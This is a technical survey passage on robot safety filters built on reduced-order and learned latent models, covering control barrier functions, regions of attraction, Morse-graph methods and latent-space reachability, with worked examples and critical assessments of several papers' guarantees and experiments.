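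The choice of $h$ also affects the margin. The squared distance is popular because it is smooth, but it changes faster the farther the robot is from the obstacle. For a point obstacle and a robot that may be up to 5 m away, $h=\|p\|^2-0.5^2$ has $L=10$. The margin $L\varepsilon$ is then 2, so the planner has to keep $\sqrt{0.25+2}=1.5$ m away instead of 0.7 m. The extra 0.8 m comes entirely from the formula, since the safety requirement and the tracking error are unchanged.

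### Barrier functions on the reduced model

Many robots come with a tracking controller that is hard to modify. The user sends a velocity command, and the robot follows it as closely as it can. In *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models*, Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the tracking controller as fixed and choose velocity commands that it can follow safely.

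An encoder $z=E(x)$ maps the full state $x$ to the reduced state, and a second map $\psi(x)$ gives the reduced model's input. For a drone whose state includes position, orientation and velocity, $E$ keeps the horizontal position and $\psi$ keeps the horizontal velocity. The reduced model is $\dot z=v$, a point that moves at whatever velocity $v$ it receives. This equation is exact, since velocity is the rate of change of position. The error comes from treating velocity as an input, because the drone's velocity is part of its state and takes time to reach the commanded value $\kappa(z)$.

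A simulation function $V(x)$, adapted from Girard and Pappas's work on approximate simulation, measures how far the drone is from obeying the command:

$$V(x)\ge\rho\,\|\psi(x)-\kappa(E(x))\|^2,\qquad \dot V\le-\lambda V+\iota.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the rate at which the tracking error decays, and $\iota$ allows for an error that never quite disappears. On the reduced model, the safety filter chooses commands that satisfy

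$$\nabla h\cdot\kappa\ >\ -\alpha h+\tfrac1\eta\|\nabla h\|^2,$$

which is the usual barrier condition with an extra term to absorb tracking errors. The certificate for the full system is

$$B(x)=h(E(x))-\tfrac1\mu V(x).$$

If $\iota=0$ and

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \alpha+\frac{\eta\mu}{4\rho},$$

a drone that starts with $B\ge0$, in the region where the tracking bound applies, stays there and so never has $h<0$. To see why, write $e$ for the velocity error. It can lower $\dot h$ by at most $\|\nabla h\|\|e\|$. The extra term in the filter covers all of this except $\eta\|e\|^2/4$, which is at most $\eta V/(4\rho)$. Meanwhile the decay of $V$ raises $B$ at a rate of at least $\lambda V/\mu$. The condition on $\lambda$ ensures that the gain covers the remaining loss, so $\dot B\ge-\alpha B$. The argument uses the gradient of $h$ only where the drone is, so the squared distance carries no penalty here.

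The method handles mixed fibers by making $B$ depend on the full state. Two drones over the same spot have the same $z$ and $h$, but if one hovers as commanded and the other flies quickly towards the obstacle, the second has a larger $V$ and may fall outside the certified set. The method uses the reduced model to choose the commands and uses $V$ to account for the part of the state that the encoder dropped.

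When a steady error remains ($\iota>0$), the guarantee only keeps $h$ above $-\iota/(\alpha\mu)$, so an engineer who needs $h\ge0$ has to tighten the requirement by that amount.

The condition on $\lambda$ requires the robot to correct its velocity faster than the filter lets it approach an obstacle. Consider a robot at distance $x$ from a wall whose controller applies the acceleration $-4(\dot x-v)$, and suppose that the filter commands its fastest permitted approach, $v=-\alpha x$. (This leaves out the extra term.) The motion follows

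$$\ddot x+4\dot x+4\alpha x=0.$$

With $\alpha=1$ the robot settles at the wall without crossing it. With $\alpha=2$ the solution oscillates, and a robot that starts 3 m away at the commanded 6 m/s goes 0.2 m into the wall. This controller's error decays at a rate of 4 per second when the command is constant. That is twice $\alpha$ but still too slow, because the command changes as the robot moves. So $\lambda$ has to describe how the controller tracks the filter's actual commands, since a decay rate measured with constant commands can be misleading.

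Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a drone flying around a cylinder. The drone violated the safety constraint with $\alpha=2$ but not with $\alpha=1$ or $\alpha=0.5$, while changing $\eta$ had little effect. They also tested the filter on ARCHER, a one-legged hopping robot that steers with flywheels. An operator sent it joystick commands that did not account for the obstacles, and a filter with $\alpha=0.4$ corrected them. The robot avoided every obstacle in the demonstration.

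### What input limits add

The reduced model $\dot z=v$ can stop or reverse instantly, but the robot it represents may not be able to. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, Molnar and Ames (2023) simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables that followed a unicycle model with three (two for position and one for heading). They required the robot to walk at 0.1 to 0.2 m/s and turn at no more than 0.3 rad/s. With a minimum speed, a filter can no longer stop the robot in front of an obstacle, and an ordinary barrier condition may require a command outside these limits.

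Their solution relies on a backup manoeuvre that respects the limits, here turning away from the obstacle as fast as possible and leaving at full speed. The filter predicts where the reduced model would go if the manoeuvre started now. It accepts a state if the next four seconds of the manoeuvre are safe and end in a small set of states from which the manoeuvre is known to keep the model safe forever. Every accepted state therefore has at least one safe command, which is to carry out the manoeuvre.

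This reasoning covers the reduced model. If the mismatch between the two models dies out faster than the filter lets the safety margins shrink, Molnar and Ames prove that the full system is also safe, starting from a somewhat smaller set. If a mismatch remains, they add a correction similar to the $\eta$ term above. With their settings, a mismatch that settles at 0.1 m/s would let the robot intrude by up to 2.5 cm. But the corrected condition is stricter, so the backup manoeuvre may no longer satisfy it. They couldn't prove that an admissible command always exists, so their program allows violations of the condition at a very high penalty. In the simulation, the robot's centre still stayed the required 0.75 m from the centre of the obstacle (0.45 m for the obstacle and 0.3 m for the robot's size). Without the correction, the robot came closer to a violation.

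### When the robot tracks worse than expected

All these guarantees assume a bound on tracking error, which someone has to establish separately for each combination of robot, controller and reduced model. If a payload halves the acceleration available to the robot on the line, its bound doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 m. A plan that keeps 0.7 m away then guarantees only 0.3 m of clearance instead of the required 0.5 m, and the planner will not detect the shortfall.

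Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024) write in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions* that exponential tracking with no lasting error "never holds in practice", and that engineers usually approximate the terms in the filter conservatively until the robot behaves safely. When the tracking controller is a black box, Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend starting with very small $\alpha$ and $\eta$ and increasing them until performance is adequate. Both approaches are reasonable engineering, but the assurance then comes from tests and holds only for the conditions tested.

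The predictive barrier function that Compton and colleagues propose replaces the general bound with a correction for each state. The filter on the reduced model becomes

$$\nabla h\cdot v\ \ge\ -\alpha h+\delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ is the smallest correction that keeps the full system safe from state $x$ onwards. To estimate it, they simulate the full robot under the current correction, find the worst violation of the barrier condition along the way and raise $\delta$ in proportion. They prove that a suitable correction exists whenever the tracking error stays bounded and decays fast enough towards its limit.

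In the wall example with $\alpha=2$, a constant correction of 0.4 keeps the robot from crossing the wall when it starts up to 3 m away at the commanded speed, but it also makes the robot always stop 0.2 m short. A correction that depends on the full state can be large when the robot is moving fast and zero when it is moving very slowly.

Simulating the robot several times for every decision is slow, so Compton and colleagues trained a neural network to predict $\delta$. They penalised underestimates more than overestimates, and they varied the robot's centre of mass during training because ARCHER is very sensitive to its centre of mass and tracks worse in reality than in simulation. They then had ARCHER hop through a cluttered area with each of three filters. The robot violated the constraint several times with the uncorrected filter, but stayed safe with both the filter that simulated online,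 at about 5 Hz, and the learned filter, at 100 Hz. At 100 Hz, the correction varies within a single hop. It rises while the robot is in the air and can't change its velocity, then drops when the foot touches the ground. A filter that used only the horizontal position would need the mid-air correction all the time.

The safety proof assumes the exact $\delta$, an unlimited time horizon and a correct model. The network approximates $\delta$ from simulations of limited length, so the evidence for safety on hardware is the trial, in which ARCHER stayed safe.

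### A general rule for transferring a barrier function

Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, looked for conditions that would cover any pair of models. Given a barrier function $b_1$ for the reduced model, they define one for the robot as

$$b_2(x)=b_1(\Pi(x))-\phi\big(V(\Pi(x),x)\big).$$

Here $\Pi(x)$ is the reduced state closest to $x$, as measured by a simulation function $V$, and $\phi$ converts the remaining distance into a safety margin. The margin has to satisfy

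$$\phi'(s)\,\alpha_V(s)\ \ge\ \alpha_b(\phi(s))+r(s)\quad\text{for all } s\ge0,$$

where $\alpha_V$ is the rate at which $V$ decays, $\alpha_b$ the rate at which $b_1$ may shrink and $r$ a bound on the effect of the mismatch between the two sets of equations. If all three are proportional to $s$, with constants $c_V$, $c_b$ and $c_r$, then $\phi(s)=cs$ works when $c_V>c_b$ and $c\ge c_r/(c_V-c_b)$. Tracking again has to be faster than the approach to danger. The attraction of the rule is that it involves a single variable $s$, however many variables the robot has.

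However, the proof has a gap. A barrier function guarantees that *some* input satisfies the barrier condition, but the proof applies the condition to whichever reduced input corresponds to the robot's action. If that step were valid, every action would be safe, including flying straight at an obstacle. The theorem must also assume that in every state, at least one action available to the robot corresponds to a safe input of the reduced model.

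In Bousias and colleagues' example, the reduced model is a point that can accelerate in any direction, while the robot is a quadrotor, whose propellers push only along its own axis. A level quadrotor flying horizontally towards an obstacle at the same height can't brake until it tilts. Safety depends on whether the quadrotor can reproduce the reduced model's motion, but their simulation function establishes only that the reduced model can always reproduce the quadrotor's.

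In their simulation, the filtered quadrotor avoided every obstacle on a route where the unfiltered one would have collided. This doesn't test the margin, because the closest reduced state has exactly the quadrotor's position and velocity, so $V=0$, $\phi(0)=0$ and $b_2=b_1$. For less convenient pairs of models, someone still has to find $V$. Bousias and colleagues acknowledge that this can be difficult and suggest learning it from data.

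### Learning disturbances only where the obstacles are

Data can also replace assumed limits on wind and other disturbances, but learning a probability distribution in many dimensions takes an enormous number of samples. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number by learning only the part of the distribution that affects collisions.

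Their robot has linear equations, or equations that a change of variables makes linear, and a feedback controller that pulls it back towards the plan. Its deviation from the plan therefore follows the same random process whatever the plan is, so they can learn that process once from recorded trajectories, much as FaSTrack solves its game once. For each time step they build an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution within a certain radius of the recorded samples. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The planner accepts a step only if the collision probability is low enough under the worst distribution in the set.

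With $N$ samples in $n$ dimensions, the radius shrinks roughly as $N^{-1/n}$. (The paper prints the exponent as $-n$, evidently a typo.) Halving the radius takes about 256 times as much data in eight dimensions and about 4 times as much in two. For a drone described by eight variables and moving among obstacles on a plane, Gracia and colleagues therefore learn the distribution of the two position coordinates directly.

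Dropping the speed was disastrous for the braking car, but it does no harm here because the method does not infer the drone's future from its position alone. Whether the drone is touching an obstacle at a given moment depends only on its position, so the projected distribution gives exactly the same collision probability as the full one. Speed does affect where the drone will be later, but the samples already include that effect because they record its actual position at each later step, as determined by all eight variables. For steps without their own samples, Gracia and colleagues use the full equations to bound the change in the distribution.

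The drone also has a limit on its control effort, which depends on other combinations of the eight variables. The method learns a second two-dimensional set for this limit and adds the two risks. If the drone avoids the obstacles with probability at least 0.995 and respects the control limit with probability at least 0.99, it does both with probability at least 0.985, regardless of how the two events are related. The sum is an upper bound, so the actual risk may be lower.

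In simulation, the planner found a path for the drone in every run in three environments, taking 4 to 10 seconds on average, and all simulated flights along example paths succeeded. But the method used 100 million samples, which is realistic for a simulator but hardly for a physical drone. It also requires the disturbances to have known size limits and to be independent from one step to the next. The guaranteed probability applies to each time step separately, so a 1% risk per step could add up to as much as 50% over 50 steps.

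## Safe regions learned from data and expressed as probabilities

Gracia and colleagues used probability to describe the wind and other disturbances acting on a robot whose equations they knew. Probability can also be used to describe what an encoder discards, by estimating the share of states on a mixed fiber that are safe. This estimate requires only a simulator or recorded runs, not an error bound or a tracking controller of known accuracy, but it is easy to misread.

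### Safety as a successful recovery

Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, developed this approach for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trying out actions. On a real robot, some of those actions would cause a crash. They therefore paired the learning controller with a fixed corrective controller, such as one that returns a drone to hovering, and called a state safe if the corrective controller can recover from it. If $\Phi(t;x)$ is the motion that starts at $x$ under the corrective controller, and the origin stands for hovering, these states form the region of attraction

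$$\mathcal R=\{x:\ \lim_{t\to\infty}\Phi(t;x)=0\}.$$

This safe region is a closed, invariant subset of $\mathcal R$. It can be smaller than the largest safe region, because another corrective controller might recover from states that this one can't. If the region were known, letting the learning controller act freely inside it and switching to the corrective controller at the boundary would keep the robot safe, because the robot moves continuously and can't leave without reaching the boundary.

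Nobody can compute this region for a robot with ten or more variables, so Zhou and colleagues picked a few physical quantities, found a safe region for a reduced model of those quantities, and divided the reduced space into cells. They give three reasons why the reduced model's safe region can be wrong for the robot: the robot may be unable to reproduce the reduced model's recovery, it may have extra inputs that let it recover where the reduced model cannot, and some fibers contain both safe and unsafe states. They therefore gave each cell a probability of safety $\Gamma$, which their later work calls the safety assessment function. The corrective controller takes over as soon as $\Gamma$ drops to a chosen threshold.

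With this change, the argument about crossing the boundary no longer holds, because a robot in an accepted cell may already be outside the true safe region. The corrective controller then takes over too late.

### Three numbers for each cell

A cell with one success in two recovery attempts and a cell with fifty in a hundred both have a success rate of 50%, but the evidence for the second is much better. To tell such cells apart, Zhou and colleagues used belief function theory, which gives each cell three belief masses that add up to 1. The masses are $b_s$ for safe, $b_u$ for unsafe, and $\mu$ for undecided because there is too little evidence. The probability $\Gamma$ is the safe mass alone, so undecided mass counts against accepting the cell.

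The worked example has four variables, which the encoder adds in pairs, mapping $(x_a,x_b,x_c,x_d)$ to $(x_a+x_b,\ x_c+x_d)$. The reduced model's safe region is a disc of radius 3, and each cell is 1 unit wide. A cell whose centre lies in the disc starts with the masses (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

Suppose the corrective controller then succeeds from (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) and fails from (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5). Both states fall in the same cell. For $n$ real recoveries, $k$ of them successful, the masses are

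$$\mu_F=0.1\,e^{-0.5(n-1)},\qquad b_s^F=\frac kn(1-\mu_F),\qquad b_u^F=\frac{n-k}{n}(1-\mu_F),$$

which gives (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). The final step combines the two sources and gives more weight to the one with less undecided mass:

$$b_s=\frac{0.8\cdot0.9\cdot0.06+0.47\cdot0.94\cdot0.1}{0.1+0.06-2\cdot0.1\cdot0.06}\approx0.59.$$

The other two masses become 0.34 and 0.07. A new state such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which also falls in this cell, now has an estimated 0.59 probability of being safe. It meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.8.

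If eight more trials bring the total to five successes in ten, the same formulas give about (0.50, 0.50, 0.002). The undecided mass has almost disappeared, but the cell is as mixed as before. The undecided mass also shrinks faster than the statistical uncertainty. At the 95% confidence level, five successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, so an undecided mass of 0.002 greatly understates the uncertainty that remains after ten trials.

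In this first version, the supervisor (the component that decides when to switch controllers) uses a function of the full state rather than reading the cell's value directly. Zhou and colleagues fitted this function to the real outcomes and to many sampled states, each labelled with its cell's value. Near a recorded failure, the supervisor can therefore reject a state that it would accept based on the cell's value alone.

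### Hand-picked features on a drone

The main test used the Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter. Zhou and colleagues kept only its roll rate and pitch rate, so they could plot the result, and began with a safe region of ±4 rad/s in each. They then trained a reinforcement learning program to fly the simulated drone by setting its motor speeds.

| Supervisor in simulation | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
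| None | 25% |
| Real outcomes only, threshold 0.5 | 58% |
| Full method, threshold 0.2 | 53% |
| Full method, threshold 0.5 | 77% |
| Full method, threshold 0.8 | 91% |

Adding the reduced model at the same threshold raised the success rate from 58% to 77%. The threshold of 0.8 was safest but could restrict the learning program so much that it ended with a worse controller.

On the real drone, with a threshold of 0.5, the corrective controller succeeded in 89% of recoveries. This task was easier than the simulated one because the learning program set only angles and thrust, leaving the motor speeds to an on-board controller. In another simulation, a walking humanoid whose 16 relevant variables were reduced to four recovered 79% of the time. Zhou and colleagues accept that the method only suits tasks where some failures are tolerable, since the supervisor finds unsafe states by visiting them.

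Roll and pitch rates don't show whether a drone is level or upside down. The estimated probability of safety stayed close to 0.5 in some cells, and on the real drone the supervisor's cell map labelled many failed recoveries as safe. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking for this during learning and, if the error rate is high, starting again with another reduced model. To choose that model, one can compare states that share a cell but had different outcomes, then add the variable that differs most between them to the encoder. This is a sensible way to reduce the mixing of outcomes within cells, but each added variable multiplies the number of cells.

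### Learning the features from simulated recoveries

Choosing good features by hand takes a detailed understanding of the robot and several attempts. In their work on a learned low-dimensional representation, Zhou and colleagues replaced the choice with a calculation, which needs only an approximate simulator:

1. They simulate the corrective controller from many random states, and record each trajectory and whether the recovery succeeded.
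2. They measure the distance $\omega_{ij}$ between every pair of trajectories by dynamic time warping. This method stretches or compresses time to align two trajectories before adding up the remaining differences, so the same recovery performed slightly later counts as similar.
3. They divide each distance by the largest one, and add 0.01 if one recovery succeeded and the other failed:

$$\Omega_{ij}=\frac{\omega_{ij}}{\omega_{\max}}+\begin{cases}0.01&\text{if the outcomes differ}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

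4. They apply t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a plane, which places states with a small $\Omega_{ij}$ close together.
5. t-SNE gives positions only for the states it was run on, so they train a neural network with two layers of 128 neurons to predict a state's position from its variables. This network is the encoder.
6. They divide the plane into a 60 by 60 grid and calculate belief masses for each of the 3,600 cells.

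The penalty for different outcomes is deliberately small. A large penalty would separate successes from failures in the plot, but the positions would then contain little information about the robot's trajectories, which relate one state to another.

This approach changes what the encoder keeps instead of accepting a mixed fiber. A hand-picked encoder keeps the variables that somebody expects to matter, whereas this one sorts states by what happens to them under the corrective controller. For the braking car, it might map a slow car near the wall and a fast car far from the wall to nearby points if their braking trajectories are similar. The disadvantage is that its two coordinates have no physical meaning. If an encoder keeps the roll and pitch rates, an engineer knows exactly which variables are missing, but nobody can tell from the learned map which states it has merged.

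Clear separation between safe and unsafe states at step 4 is weak evidence that the encoder works, because the outcomes helped determine the states' positions. The encoder has to place new states correctly without knowing their outcomes, and any error can put safe and unsafe states in the same cell.

### Correcting the simulator with real outcomes

Each simulated success in a cell contributes the masses (0.6, 0, 0.4), and each failure contributes (0, 0.6, 0.4). The 0.4 allows for differences between the simulator and the real robot. When all sources are equally uncertain, the combination formula averages them. A cell in which every simulated recovery succeeded therefore has a safe mass of 0.6, whether it contains three recoveries or three hundred, and no cell would pass a threshold of 0.6 or more until real outcomes are available. Cells with fewer than three simulated states start at (0.05,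 0.55, 0.4), which treats them as probably unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues use each real outcome twice. First, they simulate the same starting state and check whether the simulated outcome agrees with the real one. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these comparisons to predict how likely the simulator is to be right at each training state. Where the prediction is precise enough, they adjust the masses from that training state, which can reduce its undecided mass from 0.4 to as little as 0.1. Second, they count the real successes and failures in each cell and combine the result with the simulated estimate, as in the worked cell above.

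The updates change the cells' values but not the encoder. If the real robot is very different from the simulated one, states that the encoder correctly grouped in simulation may lead to different outcomes on the real robot. More real data will then show that the cell is mixed, but only retraining the encoder could separate the states.

### The quadcopter test

Zhou and colleagues tested the learned encoder on a simulated quadcopter with 12 variables. They drew 10,000 training states at a height of 2 m, with any orientation, velocities of up to 3 m/s along each axis and rotation rates of up to 10 rad/s about each axis. The "real" drone was a second simulation, with the mass lowered from 1 to 0.8 kg and the maximum lift from 200 to 145 N. These changes partly cancel out, so the greatest acceleration the lift can produce falls only from 200 to about 181 m/s².

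For comparison, a simpler encoder kept only the two horizontal velocities. On states near hovering, tilted by at most 60° and rotating at no more than 3 rad/s, it separated safe from unsafe states reasonably well, and the learned encoder was only slightly better. Over the whole range of states, many of the velocity cells had values close to 0.5, because a level drone and a tumbling one can have the same horizontal velocity. The learned encoder still gave a clear boundary between safe and unsafe regions.

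The advantage is plausible, but the main evidence for it is coloured maps of the cells, which can make cells look less mixed than they are. The final map used 2,000 real outcomes for 3,600 cells, fewer than one per cell on average, and a mixed cell can't be identified from a single outcome. An error rate on new states would be a better test. Also, the hand-picked features in this comparison were horizontal velocities, while the earlier Crazyflie experiment used roll and pitch rates, so the result doesn't establish how much the learned encoder improves on that experiment.

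### What the probability refers to

As with the braking car, $\Gamma$ describes the states in a cell rather than a particular robot, and its value depends on how often each state occurs. For the car 10 m from the wall, $\Gamma$ was 0.5 when speeds were uniformly distributed. If most cars are slow, with speeds following the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, $\Gamma$ rises to 0.95, and the distance counts as safe at a threshold of 0.9.

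Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because the controller determines which states the robot visits, and the controller keeps changing as it learns. The robot may approach a cell mainly from its dangerous side, even if most of the states in the cell are safe.

The threshold doesn't predict the success rate either. Recoveries start when the estimate drops to the threshold, so accurate estimates should give success rates of roughly 20%, 50% and 80% for the three thresholds in the Crazyflie simulation. The actual rates were 53%, 77% and 91%. The estimates may have been too pessimistic near the boundary, but the corrective controller also took over whenever the drone sank below 0.7 m, which affects the rates. Setting the threshold from held-out recoveries, as conformal calibration does, could correct the average, but only for new cases similar to the held-out ones.

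### Choosing the training states

Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2021), in *Data Generation Method for Learning a Low-dimensional Safe Region*, measured the effect of sampling directly. They used a simulated pendulum with three links and six variables, which had to trace a circle with its tip without letting the first link hit the ground. They trained the encoder on 1,000 states, drawn in one of three ways: uniformly from the whole state space, from a normal distribution fitted to the states that the pendulum visits under random control, or half from each. The second method gives many states close to upright, most of them safe. The threshold was 0.8 throughout, and they kept the initial estimate fixed during learning to isolate the effect of the training data. (This requires a smaller undecided mass than the 0.4 used for the quadcopter.)

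With the same threshold and the first two links 10% heavier than in the training simulation, the corrective controller succeeded in 80.8% of recoveries with the fitted distribution, 91.0% with the mixture and 99.7% with uniform sampling. Success rates fell when the links were heavier still, though uniform sampling remained the most robust. But uniform sampling also restricted the learning controller so much that its final performance was worse, while the other two datasets allowed it to learn the task well.

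To explain this, Zhou and colleagues adapted a bound from learning theory:

$$\epsilon_{\text{real}}\ \le\ \epsilon_{\text{sim}}+\tfrac12\,d(\mathcal D,\mathcal D_n)+\min\{E_1,E_2\}.$$

The left side is the share of visited states that the supervisor classifies wrongly. The first term on the right is the supervisor's error on the training distribution $\mathcal D_n$, and the second measures how much $\mathcal D_n$ differs from the distribution $\mathcal D$ of states that the real system visits. $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of states whose simulated and real outcomes differ, under $\mathcal D_n$ and $\mathcal D$ respectively. Better sampling can reduce the second term, but only a better simulator can reduce the last term.

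The bound implies that training states should resemble those the robot will visit, yet uniform sampling gave the safest results. This is because the bound counts both kinds of error equally, even though accepting an unsafe state can damage the robot and rejecting a safe one only slows learning. Uniform sampling probably makes more errors in total, but most of them are rejections of safe states.

The bound is also less useful for a lossy encoder than it appears, because its proof assumes that the supervisor could have learned the true division into safe and unsafe states. With a fixed encoder and mixed fibers, no rule based on the latent state can match that division. The bound then holds only if one measures $d$ over a larger set of rules, which can make it looser. And since nobody knows $\mathcal D$ in advance, the bound can guide sampling but can't certify a supervisor.

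### Regions of attraction in a latent space

A different way to learn a region of attraction is to predict where each latent state will eventually end up. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, do this with a Morse graph, a map of the possible long-term behaviours of a system. They start from recorded trajectories of a robot under a fixed controller and need no equations. The method has five steps:

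1. They train three neural networks together: an encoder, a decoder that reconstructs the full state, and a latent model that predicts the next latent state.
2. They divide the latent space, usually a square, into cells and keep those that contain encoded data, along with their neighbours.
3. They run the latent model from each corner of a cell and draw a disc around every predicted point. The cell gets an arrow to each cell that a disc touches.
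4. They merge cells that can reach one another into a single node. The nodes where the system can stay indefinitely, and that lead nowhere else, are the attractors.
5. They mark an attractor as a success if the recorded successful runs end there. Its region of attraction consists of the cells that lead to that attractor and to no other.

The radius of the discs is $Ld/2$, where $d$ is the diagonal of a cell and $L$ limits how much the latent model can stretch distances. Every point in a square cell lies within $d/2$ of some corner, so the model must send it to within $Ld/2$ of that corner's predicted position. The arrows therefore include every move the latent model can make, even though only a finite number of corners are checked.

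For a 12-variable test system with two attractors, the coarsest grid that reveals both has $5\cdot3^{12}$ (about 2.7 million) cells in the full space, while the latent grid has about 2,000. Vieira and colleagues also applied the method to much larger systems, using two latent variables for each. In the table, precision is the share of accepted starting states from which the controller succeeded, and recall is the share of successful starting states that the method accepted.

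| System | Variables | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% |
| Cart-pole | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% |
| Humanoid standing up | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% |
| Humanoid with limited speed | 67 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% |
| Three-fingered hand lifting a cube | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% |

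The pendulum and cart-pole results are good, because most starts fail and the method still accepts few failures. The humanoid's 91% precision, with two latent variables, is only slightly better than accepting every start. With three latent variables, the method accepted the entire latent space and had a precision of 89%, so about 11 of every 100 starts fail. With two, it accepts about 81 of the 89 successful starts, and a precision of 91% means that it also accepts about 8 of the 11 failures. As a safety check, it would miss most of the dangerous starts. The cube-lifting result is also close to what accepting everything would give.

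Larger discs make the method more cautious. For the humanoid, doubling $L$ raised precision only from 91% to 92%, while recall fell from 91% to 56%. Quadrupling the original $L$ left precision at 92% and lowered recall to 48%. Many failing starts probably lie deep inside the accepted region, since a wider margin should have removed more of the errors if they came mainly from states near the boundary. The encoder may place these failing starts among the successful ones, or the latent model may predict their motion wrongly.

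The discs cover everything the latent model can do, but they don't account for the difference between the latent model and the robot. On a mixed fiber, that difference is unavoidable because the model predicts one next latent state for the whole fiber. If the encoder for the braking car kept only the distance, all cars at 10 m would have the same predicted future, although half of them stop and half hit the wall. Whether the method leaves a cell undecided depends on the grid and the discs, so a mixed cell can still get a definite label. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that MORALS doesn't give a conservative estimate of the true region of attraction, which they attribute to randomness in training the networks.

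### The same method from camera images

In *V-MORALS*, Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) replace the recorded states with images. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so its fiber contains the same pose at every speed. They therefore encode several consecutive frames together, after reducing each to a black-and-white outline of the robot. They also train the encoder to group successful runs together, apart from failed ones. All their tests are simulated. The table gives precision, then recall.

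| Task | Two latent variables | Three latent variables |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 91%, 38% | 100%, 73% |
| Cart-pole, classical controller | 29%, 30% | 100%, 68% |
| Cart-pole, learned controller | 73%, 14% | 99%, 73% |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 100%, 49% | 97%, 70% |
| Pendulum | 41%, 88% | 100%, 47% |

Aladin and colleagues conclude that two latent variables are too few to capture the motion. That can't fully explain the pendulum result, because an angle and a rotation rate describe a pendulum's motion completely, and MORALS reached 94% precision with two latent variables when it was given the state. The encoder apparently did not extract those two quantities well from images, and a third variable made the task easier.

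A precision of 100% is weaker evidence of safety when the test is small. The humanoid figures are consistent with a test in which the method accepted 132 starts and none failed. A method with a true failure rate of 2% would produce that result about 7% of the time.

Aladin and colleagues describe the computed regions as a formal guarantee of the long-term outcome. For the same reasons as in MORALS, this guarantee applies at most to the latent model. Their definition is also looser, because it includes every cell with at least one path to the attractor. A cell may have one path to success and another to failure, so a guarantee would have to cover all of its paths.

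The images also have to be clean. When Aladin and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid images and retrained the networks on them, the F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.54 to 0.26 with two latent variables and from 0.84 to 0.30 with three. They attribute the drop to the decoder, which could no longer reconstruct the images well.

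## Safety filters on learned representations of sensor data

V-MORALS predicts where a robot will end up under one fixed controller, but a safety filter depends on whether any action can still prevent a failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a way to estimate this from camera images, even for failures that nobody can write down as equations. In the paper's main example, a robot arm picks up an open bag of Skittles. The full state would have to include every sweet and every fold in the bag, and there is no practical formula for the failure set, but a person can tell from a photo of the table whether sweets have spilled.

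### Reachability inside a world model

Their filter replaces each part of the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation with something learned from recordings:

1. They record the robot's images, arm positions and actions, including some failures, and train a world model on them. The encoder turns each observation into a latent state $z$, and the predictor estimates the next latent state $z'$ for a given action $a$.
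2. People label the images that show a failure. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give negative values for these and positive values for the rest, and takes the place of the function $c(x)$.
3. They solve the safety recursion with predicted latent states instead of equations of motion:

$$V(z)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb E[V(z')]\}.$$

4. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If $V$ is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over and tries to make $V$ as large as possible.

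The classifier detects only failures that have already happened, while $V$ should become negative as soon as a failure is unavoidable. In a simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one failed attempt, $V$ was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen over.

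The encoder's purpose here is to make the future easier to predict, rather than to make the state small enough for a grid, as in the grid-based methods. For the Skittles task, the latent state has 98,304 numbers, about a quarter as many as the two camera images it summarises but still too many for any grid solver. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train neural networks for $V$ and the backup policy by reinforcement learning, using only the world model's predictions. Like other learned value functions, $V$ has no error bound.

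They compared the result with a known answer by simulating a car that drives at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around an obstacle. The image-based $V$ classified states almost as well as a network that received the true state, with F-scores of 0.984 and 0.987. The image-based backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states that an exact controller can keep safe, and the state-based one from 246. This case is easy for an encoder because the filter received the car's heading with each image, and the two together contain the complete state.

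In the block task, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% of 50 trials, and all other trials succeeded. For the Skittles task, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without the filter.

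The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder handled the new bags well but that the predictor had never learned how they move.

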